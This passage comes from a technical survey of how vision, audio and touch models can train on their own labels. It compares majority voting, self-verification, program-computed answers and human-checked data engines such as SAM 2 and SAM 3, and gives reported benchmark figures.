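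Like the agreement filter in the touch example, all four methods can accept a mistake that the model makes often. Wu and colleagues found that training on majority votes lowered the MathVision score of the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.0% to 51.7%.

### Drawing the images with code

These methods still need a supply of images. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by having the model write code that draws the images.

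The proposer starts without an image and writes a description of one, such as a bar chart of a shop's book sales, along with an easy question, its answer and a hard question. A third copy of the model, the coder, turns the description into SVG, a language for specifying drawings, and ordinary software renders the picture. The solver then answers both questions from the picture.

The easy question tests whether the coder drew the chart correctly. For example, the description might say that the shop sold 30 novels in May, and the question asks for that number. If the solver usually reads 30 from the finished chart, the drawing is probably correct. The hard question comes without a known answer, so the method takes a vote among the solver's answers, as the other methods do.

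The program trains the coder only on descriptions that produce a valid picture in 25% to 75% of attempts. It trains the solver only on pictures whose easy question the solver answers correctly more than half the time and whose hard question has a self-consistency of 0.27 to 0.75. The proposer earns rewards for both the easy and the hard question, with adjustments that favour varied pictures and questions.

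Qwen3-VL-8B's average score over ten tests rose from 50.7% to 54.1% by the third iteration. The tests cover charts, general knowledge and hallucination as well as mathematics, although Li and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement in visual mathematics. On the four mathematics tests alone, the average rose from 47.1% to 51.3%. Two more iterations raised the overall average to 54.5%. At first, a four-billion-parameter model produced a valid picture only about 40% of the time, compared with about 70% for the larger models, so it began with less usable training data.

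Li and colleagues cap the proposer's reward from the easy question at 0.5 so that easy pictures can't dominate. When they removed the cap, more and more of the drawings contained the answer as printed text, and the average score reached only 52.3%. When they removed the penalty for repeating one type of picture, the model settled on a few types that were easy to render, such as histograms. Its score rose for one iteration, then fell to 49.4% by the third, below its starting level of 50.3% in that experiment.

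Although Li and colleagues call this training from "zero data", the starting model had already learned from large collections of images, text and code. Code also describes charts and diagrams much better than it describes photographs, because a short program can specify a bar chart exactly. The touch laboratory could use the same approach only if it had a simulator that calculates how the fingertip's pad deforms, and any errors in the simulator would carry over into the training data.

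### Models that both read and draw images

Some models can generate images directly and also answer questions about them. Checking a picture may be easier for such a model than making one. For example, it might draw two umbrellas when asked for three, but correctly count two when given the image. The model can then grade its own images by answering questions about them.

*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, based on this idea, that trains a proposer, a solver and a generator. Each is a small low-rank adapter on the same frozen model. Training alternates between understanding steps, which update the proposer and solver, and generation steps, which update the generator.

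In a generation step, the solver captions a real photograph, and the generator draws a new image from the caption. The proposer writes M questions about the photograph, and the solver answers them twice, once from the photograph and once from the drawing. The main part of the generator's reward is the average match between the answers,

S = (1/M) Σⱼ m(âⱼ, aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the answer from the photograph, âⱼ is the answer from the drawing, and m scores how well they match. If the photograph shows three red umbrellas and the drawing shows two, the question about colour earns full marks and the question about number does not. A second part of the reward compares the drawing and a new caption of it with the original caption, which tests whether the overall scene is right.

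The understanding steps deal with a weakness of voting. Thawkar and colleagues ask the solver each question in seven different wordings, but it often gives the same answer seven times even when it is unsure. The vote then shows no sign of difficulty. They therefore also look at the probabilities behind the answer, using the entropy

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the probability of each possible next token. If the solver gives "four" a probability of 0.55 and "five" 0.45, it may write "four" every time, but the entropy is 0.69. If it gives "four" 0.99 and "five" 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06. The proposer's reward uses the highest entropy among the first five tokens of the answer, ranked against recent questions. Removing this measure cost 1.8 points on MMMU in tests with one of the models, BLIP3o.

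Thawkar and colleagues used 10,000 unlabelled images and about 10,000 training steps to apply the method to three models that generate images by different techniques. One of the three, BAGEL, improved from 55.3% to 58.8% on MMMU and from 82% to 85% on GenEval, which tests whether generated images have the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The other two models also gained 3 points on GenEval.

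Training the loops separately shows how much each one contributes. The table gives the results for BLIP3o.

| Training | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 84 |
| Understanding steps only | 52.5 | 83 |
| Generation steps only | 50.6 | 86 |
| Both | 52.8 | 87 |

Generation steps alone can't change the MMMU score because they leave the solver's adapter untouched. Training with both kinds of step scores one point higher on GenEval than training with generation steps alone. This fits the claim that a better solver is a better grader, but one point is a small difference. Most of the improvement in drawing came from generation steps alone, where the grader was a solver that had not improved.

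Thawkar and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the solver limits the method, which mainly brings out abilities the model already has. One model, VARGPT-v1.1, placed objects in the requested positions only 13% of the time before training and 15% after. Using adapters instead of training all the weights also mattered. When they trained all of BLIP3o's weights on the same rewards, both scores ended slightly below their starting values.

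UniCorn (2026) similarly uses a proposer, a solver and a judge to turn the model's understanding into training signals for drawing. It mainly aims to improve image generation while keeping understanding at about the same level. Thawkar and colleagues list its version of BAGEL at 82% on GenEval, the same overall score as the original, though it was 10 points better at giving objects the right colours. It scored 53.8% on MMMU, compared with 55.3% for the original. They warn that comparisons between papers are unreliable, so the lower MMMU score is not firm evidence that the training harmed understanding.

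UniTac already describes and generates touch recordings, the two abilities this kind of loop needs. However, its descriptions would have to be accurate enough for grading the recordings it generates, which is the harder part for touch.

### A listening game with a known answer

*Audio-Zero* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a game. The game needs pairs of sound clips that are broadly alike but differ in some detail. For example, glass breaks before a dog barks in one clip and after it barks in the other.

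One model plays four listeners. The program gives one clip to a randomly chosen listener and a different clip to the other three. Over two rounds, each listener reads the earlier clues and writes a short clue about what it hears. The model then acts as a judge. It receives the majority's clip and all the clues, and names the listener whose clip was different. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody has to label the clips because the program records which listener got which one. An earlier method, Vision-Zero, used a similar game with original and edited images.

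This reward is stronger than a vote because the correct answer is drawn at random, so the model can't influence it. In a vote, the label comes from the model's own attempts, so a solver that gave the same answer to every question would always match it, and a model that consistently mistakes thunder for drums would be rewarded for the mistake. In the game, if the clues contained no information about who heard which clip, the judge would be right only 25% of the time, however confident or consistent it was. The judge can do better over many games only if the clues reflect a real difference between the sounds.

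However, the reward doesn't guarantee that the clues are correct. A model that called every dog a horse could still win by reporting that the horse came before the breaking glass. The game trains the model to notice differences, but the model has to get the words for them from its earlier training.

The clues also have a separate, less reliable reward. A program gives points for terms that describe sounds and subtracts them for repetition and for revealing who the odd listener is. Each listener also loses points for every vote it gets from the judge. This encourages the three ordinary listeners to give clear, accurate clues, but it can encourage the odd listener to be vague. In one example from late in training, the odd listener named all the right sounds but left out their order, the one detail that would have exposed it.

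Tong and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 pairs of clips and compared the results with those of AQA-TTRL, a method that trains on majority votes. TREA tests the order, number and duration of sounds, and MMAR tests more complex reasoning than MMAU does. Scores are percentages.

| Model and training | TREA | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, untrained | 40.7 | 57.5 | 41.2 |
| With majority votes | 41.5 | 58.1 | 42.2 |
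| With Audio-Zero | 48.0 | 60.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 70.0 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| With majority votes | 70.8 | 69.6 | 57.5 |
| With Audio-Zero | 74.0 | 76.3 | 66.2 |

On every test, Audio-Zero gained several times as much as voting did. It also beat two methods that train on correct answers. The methods used different training material, so the game's reward may not explain the whole gap. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio only as the judge, its TREA score rose by 5.2 points. Training only the clue-writing raised it by 4.7 points, and the full game raised it by 7.3. So the program's simple rules for good clues helped almost as much as the known answer did.

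Tong and colleagues took their pairs from Audio-alpaca, an existing dataset in which both clips in a pair share a text prompt and one is marked as better. They ignored the marks, but they still relied on other people's work in finding clips that were similar but not identical. If two clips sound the same, nobody can win the game, and if they are completely different, the game is too easy to teach much.

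A touch laboratory could produce suitable pairs. The robot could press two kinds of wool, or press the same cushion gently and then firmly, and the program would record which was which. Researchers would not need to know the right words for either recording. But the model would need enough touch vocabulary to write clues, so a round of labelling would have to come before the game.

### Describing the sense a model underuses

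A multimodal model may interpret a signal correctly but still use it poorly. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) found models that could describe a sound accurately when asked about it directly, but ignored it when answering a question about a video. The problem got worse as the prompt included more modalities.

To correct a model's neglect of a signal, Omni-Catalyst first asks the model to describe that signal in words. The model then answers the question using both the original signals and its description. This raised scores by an average of 7.29 points across seven models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score on OmniBench, for example, rose from 46.5% to 51.7%. The method also helped with motion-sensor data and brain scans, which the tested model handled badly at first.

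These gains came without training, but the model has to write a new description for every question, which slows each answer. An and colleagues also trained a model on 91,000 examples to reduce its need for this step. Training added only 2 to 3 points, and asking the trained models for a description before each answer added another 5 to 6. The largest gain from training, 2.8 points, came from using correct descriptions from the dataset. Three methods that trained on the model's own descriptions gained less. One of them, STaR, keeps the model's text when it leads to a correct answer, so it needs correct answers to the questions.

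Self-written descriptions therefore helped more in the prompt than as training data. Before another round of training, a laboratory with a newly connected touch sensor could try asking the model to describe each recording and then answer. It should also keep the recording in the prompt, because An and colleagues found that replacing the original signals with descriptions lowered the scores.

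## How well a model can check its own labels

A model can learn from its own answers only if something separates the better from the worse. In many loops the model does this itself, on the theory that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, solving a sudoku takes trial and error, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. A model might write many bad grids, pick out the few good ones, and train on those until good grids become common.

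### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this kind of selection helps text models. The model writes 128 answers to each question, then judges each one, for example by marking it correct or incorrect, or by scoring it from 1 to 10. A program drops the answers that score below a threshold, and the model trains on the rest.

Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f's answers, and let f_g stand for the answers that remain after model g has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

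gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose the touch model labels 100 recordings and gets 60 right. Its check keeps 48 of the right labels and 16 of the wrong ones, so 75% of the kept labels are right, up from 60%, and the gap is 15 points. If the check kept 80% of both the right and the wrong labels, the gap would be zero. A check that rejects right labels more often than wrong ones has a negative gap, and training on the labels it keeps would make the model worse.

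Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which is the gain as a share of the largest possible gain. Here the gain is 15 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is 37.5%.

The gap is measured on the filtered data before any training. If the trained model matches the accuracy of that data to within an error ε, its accuracy rises by at least gap − ε. Measuring the gap separately avoids the common mistake of attributing all of the improvement after training to the model's ability to check its labels. Two of the models improved by more than their gap in the first round because they also learned to write answers in the format the test required.

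### Which tasks left room for improvement

On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every kind of check. One exception that Song and colleagues list is the smallest Qwen-2 model, which had a gap of 3.4 points with one kind. With the more reliable checks, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to pre-train the model. When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger if the checker was stronger. It was smaller if the model writing the answers was stronger, because a strong writer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

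Trivia and four-by-four sudoku gave very different results. The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap in points for three Qwen-2 models.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Recognizing the right answer to a trivia question seems to take the same knowledge as giving it, so the check adds almost nothing. The sudoku result is more surprising, because the rules are simple and yet only the largest models benefited from checking. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku. If so, a model can fail at a simple check because its training data had no examples of it.

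Repeating the procedure on school mathematics brought the gap close to zero within two or three rounds, and this did not take noticeably longer with larger models. The answers also became less varied. Later versions of the model were more likely to get a question right at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. Song and colleagues think the models may have been rejecting rare correct answers.

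Combining two different checks helped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was 5.3 points with one check, 2.8 with the other, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which self-checking starts to work has probably changed since.

### The ceiling on majority voting

The proposer-solver methods mostly treat the most common answer as correct instead of asking the model to judge each answer. *TTRL* (2025) trains text models the same way on unlabelled test questions.

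Suppose the touch model has to say whether each of many objects is hard or soft. For 70% of the objects, 80% of its attempts are right. For the other 30%, only 20% are right, so the wrong answer is the most common one. Its average accuracy is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it gets the first group entirely right and the second entirely wrong. Accuracy rises to 70% and stops there. The gap falls from 8 points to zero because all the attempts now agree, so voting no longer changes the answer.

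Before training, ten attempts at an object in the second group would include at least one right answer 89% of the time. Afterwards they never would, so even a perfect outside judge would have no right answer to pick. This may be partly why variety fell in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

Taking more attempts doesn't raise the ceiling. A single attempt gives the right label for 62% of the objects, a vote of five for 68%, and a vote of 31 for almost exactly 70%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a vote of m attempts fails to pick the most common answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

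B(1 − V) + (1 − B)V, where V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

and ρ is the share of attempts that are right. With 31 attempts and ρ at 0.8 or 0.2, V is at most 0.4%. More attempts reduce V but have no effect on B. For the objects in the second group, they only make the wrong label more certain.

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors of this second kind generally can't be identified without outside supervision. In the example, the model's answers agree with each other 80% of the time in both groups, so its confidence doesn't indicate which group an object belongs to.

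If a model's majority answer is wrong, rewarding it during training makes it win the next vote by a larger margin, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Wrong majorities are also much more common on harder questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking each question during training, including how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, so that the program can intervene before the model stops producing the correct answer.

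Weak majorities can do a lot of damage under GRPO, the training method described earlier. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that if a fraction f of the attempts match the label, each matching attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). This is 0.5 when 80% agree and 1.53 when 30% agree, so each matching answer counts about three times as much when the vote is less reliable. The proposed remedy is to reward an answer only if it leads the vote clearly.

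The 70% ceiling also assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the others. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that it can. They trained a mathematics model on test questions without the answers, and its majority vote became slightly more accurate than before training, so some questions must have gained a correct majority. By the end of training, the model gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every question, as the calculation predicts.

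### Voting against checking in vision-language models

A model that could judge answers well could pick out a correct answer that appeared only once, instead of accepting the most common one. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can do this. Each model answered each question four or eight times. The researchers then either took the most common answer or gave the model all its answers and asked it to choose the best.

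The table gives percent accuracy on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The scores use four attempts, except those in the first column, which are for a single answer generated by picking the most probable token at each step. All five models had already been trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

| Model | Single answer | Own choice, with diagram | Own choice, no diagram | Majority vote |
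|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

With the diagram available, three of the five models did worse by choosing among four answers than by answering once. Wu and colleagues say that the two VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of judging the answers. Voting beat the model's own choice in 19 of 20 comparisons, which included a second test, MathVista, and both numbers of attempts.

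Wu and colleagues emphasize that the models sometimes judged better without the image. Over the same 20 comparisons, leaving out the image helped in ten, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. So the image neither hurt nor much helped the models' judging overall, even though the questions were about images.

*Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU, a test of university-level questions. The model scored 47.1% with one answer, 48.6% with a vote over four answers, and 45.2% when it judged the four answers itself.

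The wording of the check also matters. In *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller Qwen model answered a question, judged its answer, and tried again if it judged the answer wrong. Across five ways of asking for the verdict, its final score ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% on a test of general questions about photographs, but varied by less than a point on ScienceQA. The team also had the model write and answer its own check questions before giving a verdict. It scored 51.7% with one check question and 50.2% with three, because more checking gave it more chances to make mistakes.

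### Asking about one object at a time

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They had LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, describe 500 photographs, and compared the descriptions with lists of what the photographs contained. They found that 49% of the descriptions mentioned at least one object that wasn't there.

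The same model answered a direct question about each invented object, such as "Is there a clock in the image?" If it answered no, the object was removed from the caption. This reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 14.3% to 9.3%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how a model writes. In a long description, each word depends partly on what usually comes next, so a model describing a living room may mention a clock because such descriptions often do. A direct question focuses the model on one object and reduces this effect.

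In this test, the researchers asked only about objects they already knew to be invented, and did not count how many real objects the model would also have denied. A model that answered no to every question would have scored perfectly but been useless as a filter. The generation-verification gap depends on both kinds of error, so this experiment doesn't measure it. The training method that Chen and colleagues built on the result also uses the correct object lists in part of its reward, so its success is not evidence that self-checking alone works.

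We can also use the two shares to work out how often the check failed. For every 100 objects the model mentioned, about 14.3 were invented, and it must have rejected about 5.5 of those invented objects to bring the share down to 9.3%. It therefore confirmed roughly 60% of the objects it had invented when asked about them directly.

### Do models favour their own mistakes?

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure rate on medical images. Six open vision-language models answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their verdicts were wrong 48.5% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

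A model might accept its own mistakes because it accepts almost anything. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Their statistical analysis allowed for lenient judges and for models whose mistakes were unusually convincing. All six models were still more likely to accept their own mistakes, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for other models' mistakes. A judge that accepts half of other models' mistakes would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

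When a model accepts its own wrong answer, it has probably misread the image the same way twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Having the model solve the problem again is therefore a poor way to catch errors it makes consistently.

Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. Suppose a model's first answer places fluid around the left lung in a scan, and a second attempt places it around the right. Their method, MirageCheck, turns this disagreement into a neutral question about which side the fluid is on. The model answers from the image without access to either diagnosis, and the program keeps the original answer only if the new one supports it. MirageCheck lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method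 that judged without access to the original answer. An early version caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

LLaVA-1.5 and the medical models both accepted most of their own mistakes. Across these studies, checking helps when it involves an easier question than the original one, such as whether one named object is present. It helps much less when it means solving the geometry problem or reading the scan again. Voting across several attempts does better in those cases because the model doesn't have to judge its answers, but only if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

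### Checking a signal the model has just learned

None of these studies tested touch, but three measured the effect of less familiar input. Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on medical images than on ordinary ones. The questions also differed, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

The second case is audio. *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) tested early audio-language models. Most of them described recordings about as well as a specialist captioning system, with a similar share of invented sounds, but they did badly when asked whether a particular sound was present. SALMONN-7B answered yes to 92% of these questions, although the correct answer was no for half of them, and its accuracy was only 56%.

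These models were worse at checking whether a sound was present than at describing what they heard. The information was evidently available, because a text model answered 77% of the questions correctly from the specialist system's captions and transcripts alone. Telling SALMONN-7B to listen and think carefully also made it much better at recognizing when a sound was absent. Newer audio models may no longer tend to answer "yes" when asked about absent sounds, but a newly connected touch model could easily start with the same tendency.

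The third case gives some reason for hope. In *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), eight text models learned invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. With too little training, they could neither state a fact nor recognize it. With more, they could tell a true statement from a false one but could not yet produce the answer. Eventually, in most cases, they could do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same three stages when they tested recent commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers.

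This seems to contradict the finding by Song and colleagues that checking adds nothing on trivia. Part of the explanation may be that Song and colleagues had each model filter its own wrong answers, while Davidson and colleagues mainly used wrong answers supplied from outside. If models favour their own mistakes, outside ones are easier to catch, but a self-improvement loop needs a model to catch its own.

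Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions. The models learned to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, in a self-improvement loop for touch, a model that had learned to call an object "soft" might still accept the old label "hard", so its filter could let earlier mistakes back into the training data.

The following claims about touch are inferences. A self-check, like a projector, can't recover details that the encoder has discarded. If a detail survives but the model hasn't yet learned what it means, the model will probably judge the signal as badly as it describes it. The model may then go through a middle stage, as with the invented facts, in which it can recognize a good label that it could not have written.

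A laboratory can find out which stage it has reached with about 100 recordings that people have labelled. The model labels these recordings and judges its own labels, and the laboratory calculates the gap separately for hardness, texture and temperature. The laboratory should also ask about absent properties, to check whether the model answers yes to everything. With so few recordings, chance can shift an accuracy figure by about five points, so only a large gap would justify letting the model filter its own labels.

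## Checks from people, programs and physical trials

Catching a model's consistent mistakes requires information that the model didn't produce. People can supply it by inspecting labels, programs by computing answers, and robots by acting on labels and recording what happens.

### People: from drawing outlines to repairing failures

Meta has published detailed accounts of how people and models shared the labelling for its Segment Anything models. The first, SAM (2023), outlines an object in an image when a user clicks on it or draws a box around it. It produces a mask, a record of which pixels belong to the object.

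*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended this to video with a data engine that had three phases. In the first, annotators used SAM to outline an object separately in every frame, which took 37.8 seconds a frame. In the second, they outlined it once, and an early version of SAM 2 carried the mask through the rest of the video. Annotators redrew the mask wherever it went wrong, and the average time fell to 7.4 seconds a frame. In the third, they used the finished design and only occasionally had to click to correct a mask, and the time fell to 4.5 seconds. The team retrained the model twice during the second phase and five times during the third.

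Each phase brought better software as well as a better-trained model, so these times don't show how much the loop itself contributed. A separate test isolated the effect of the data by holding the amount of training constant. Adding the data from all three phases raised the model's score from 50.0 to 62.5 on the project's own videos, and from 62.5 to 71.2 on nine other collections. The third phase added only 0.3 points on the other collections. It also lost some precision, with about 89% of its masks closely matching the ones that annotators had drawn frame by frame, and 73% for small objects.

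A second group of annotators rated every mask and returned the bad ones for repair. They also rated masks SAM 2 had produced without clicks from a person. The automatic masks they accepted made up 70% of the tracked objects in the final dataset, but adding them raised the two scores by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. One likely reason is that people mostly accepted masks the model could already draw. The rejected masks showed where the model still needed to improve, and annotators repaired a sample of them.

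### SAM 3's four phases

SAM 3 takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object. It can therefore fail in more ways than its predecessors. It may outline a bus badly, miss one of five buses, or outline a lorry when the image contains no bus. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a data engine with separate checks for these errors.

In phase 1, the team took random web images. A captioning model described each image, a parser extracted the noun phrases, and existing models proposed masks for them. One group of people accepted or rejected each mask, and another checked whether the accepted masks covered every matching object. If something was missing, a person added or corrected masks by hand. This produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, which the team used to train the first version of SAM 3.

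In phase 2, the team used these human decisions to train two AI verifiers, both based on Meta's Llama 3.2. One rates the quality of a mask, and the other judges whether the set of masks is complete. People could then focus on the pairs that failed these checks. The team retrained SAM 3 six times during this phase and added 122 million pairs.

The engine also began to search for phrases on which SAM 3 failed. It dropped phrases that the model already handled well and looked for images of rarer concepts, using a catalogue of 22.4 million entries from the public database Wikidata. It created "hard negatives", phrases that don't apply to an image but that the model wrongly matches to something in it. For a picture of a Siamese cat, for example, the engine might try "tabby cat". If the current SAM 3 outlined the Siamese cat, the phrase was a useful hard negative to add.

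Hard negatives correct a model's tendency to report finding whatever it is asked about, a fault early audio models also showed with absent sounds. Carion and colleagues measure performance with a score that multiplies mask accuracy by the model's ability to tell whether the named object is present. In a small training run, using 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised this score from 28.3 to 43.0, almost entirely because the model got better at recognizing when an object was absent.

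In phase 3, the team expanded the data to 15 collections, including art, driving and food, and sought out crowded scenes and very small objects. The AI verifiers now did most of the checking. The team retrained SAM 3 seven times and the verifiers three times, and added 19.5 million pairs. On a new kind of image, the mask verifier usually did as well as people without further training. The completeness verifier usually did worse than people at first, but caught up after training on a few thousand labels from the new collection.

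Phase 4 moved to video. The engine selected clips in which SAM 3 was likely to fail, such as those with many similar objects, and people checked and corrected all the results.

### What the AI verifiers saved

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images of food and drink, a subject that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on. The table gives the average human time per pair in seconds. In the last column, 88.5% of the phrases match nothing in the image, as in the full dataset.

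| Procedure | Phrase matches something | Phrase matches nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People correct SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check masks, then correct failures | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers check, people correct failures | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving people the model's masks to correct saved hardly any time. Dividing the work into quick checks and slower corrections saved much more, and replacing the human checkers with AI verifiers then doubled the speed. About three quarters of the time saved by the AI verifiers came from phrases that matched nothing. When there was an object to outline, people still spent two and a half minutes on each pair.

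The AI verifiers agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.7% of the time on mask quality and 81.1% on completeness. Individual annotators agreed with the majority 75.0% and 81.8% of the time. The verifiers could therefore replace a typical annotator, but comparing them with the majority can't reveal mistakes that most annotators share. Individual annotators also differed from the majority a quarter of the time on what counts as a good mask.

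When the verifiers corrected the output of the finished SAM 3 model, its score on the main image test rose from 54.0 to 62.3, compared with 72.8 for people. This generation-verification gap of 8.3 points depends on verifiers that had learned from millions of human decisions.

The team also used SAM 3 and the verifiers to label 39 million images with no human involvement. In small training runs, adding 45% of this automatic dataset to existing public data raised the score from 23.7 to 32.8. Adding instead 1% of the dataset that people had helped check and correct raised it to 34.0, even though the automatic portion contained about 500 times as many pairs. On ordinary web images, the automatic data did better, 34.5 to 30.8. The automatic set came entirely from such images, so the human-checked set's overall advantage came partly from its wider coverage.

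The food and drink images provide a fairer comparison because the team prepared the same material in three ways. SAM 3's unchecked masks improved the next model only a little. Masks filtered by AI verifiers eventually improved it about as much as masks that people had checked and corrected, but only when half of the training data came from the general human-checked dataset. Without that mixture, all three versions did worse and the human-corrected masks kept a clear lead.

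By the end, people had stopped checking most image masks, but they still repaired the failures, labelled examples from new collections and produced the test answers. They also did all the checking for video. When they started from the model's masks for video, they took 54 minutes per phrase rather than 38 without them, but found 9% more objects.

### Programs: computing the answer instead of voting

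People can't answer questions fast enough for a training loop that uses thousands per round, so the proposer-solver methods relied on majority votes. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes VQS, a method that computes the answers instead.

Suppose the image is a chart of monthly rainfall. The model converts it into a structured record, called a parse, that lists every month and its value. A fixed program picks two months from the parse, writes the question "How much higher is May than March?" and subtracts 31 from 62 to get the answer. For a photograph, the parse lists objects, their attributes and their positions, and for a diagram it lists the labelled parts and the arrows between them. The researchers wrote 70 families of question templates by hand. The model rewords each question to sound natural, but it can't change the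 stored answer.

The program subtracts reliably, but it may be working from a wrong parse. If the model misreads the value for May as 52, the program will compute a wrong answer without any sign of a problem. Human raters found that 87.6% of the facts in VQS's parses were correct, even after the parser had been trained. If errors were independent, an answer that depended on three facts would have all three right only 67% of the time.

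VQS therefore turns each fact that the program used into a short claim, such as "the value for May is 62", and has the model judge whether it is true. If the model rejects any claim, VQS drops the question. A second filter has the model answer the question four times without the image, and drops it if more than half of those answers are correct. A third filter drops questions that the solver always or never gets right, since it learns almost nothing from them under GRPO. Most of the solver's reward then comes from matching the computed answer.

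The same claims help to train the parser. For each image, the model writes four parses, and VQS scores a parse z by the share of its claims that the checker accepts:

P(z) = (accepted claims in z) / (all claims in z).

The best parse becomes a training example if it contains at least four claims and its score is at least 0.10 above the average for the four parses. If the scores are 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, for example, the average is 0.75 and VQS keeps the first parse. If all four score 1.00, it keeps none, because choosing one over the others would not improve the parser. This rule selected 4,792 parses from 12,000 images.

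### How VQS compares with earlier methods

Heakl and colleagues had people check answers to 500 questions. The answers came from VQS, a majority vote over five attempts, and a model that judged those attempts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported in the paper.

| Source of the answer | Answers kept | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 380 | 359 | 21 |
| Majority vote | 460 | 351 | 109 |
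| Model as judge | 454 | 373 | 81 |

VQS kept fewer answers than voting or the judge, but about as many correct ones. Of the answers it kept, 94.4% were correct, compared with 76.4% for voting and 82.2% for the judge.

The next table shows the average gain from each training method, in percentage points over ten benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. VisPlay, EvoLMM and Vision-Zero appeared earlier. iReasoner also rewards agreement between the steps of the model's reasoning. VISE rewards the model for locating the same object after a known change to the image, such as a rotation.

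| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

At all three model sizes, VQS improved all ten scores and had the largest average gain, though another method scored higher in 5 of the 30 comparisons. ScienceQA and MMMU, which have many questions about charts and diagrams, account for about half of the total improvement in the smallest and largest models and two thirds in the middle one. VQS also improved three models from other families, by 1.5 to 1.8 points. These results come from a single round, and the smallest model continued to improve in two more.

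The need for hand-written templates is a drawback. With only 10 families of questions, the smallest model gained 1.9 points instead of 3.18. When Heakl and colleagues had a model write both the questions and the programs, only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed, and the solver scored a point lower.

### Who checks the extracted facts?

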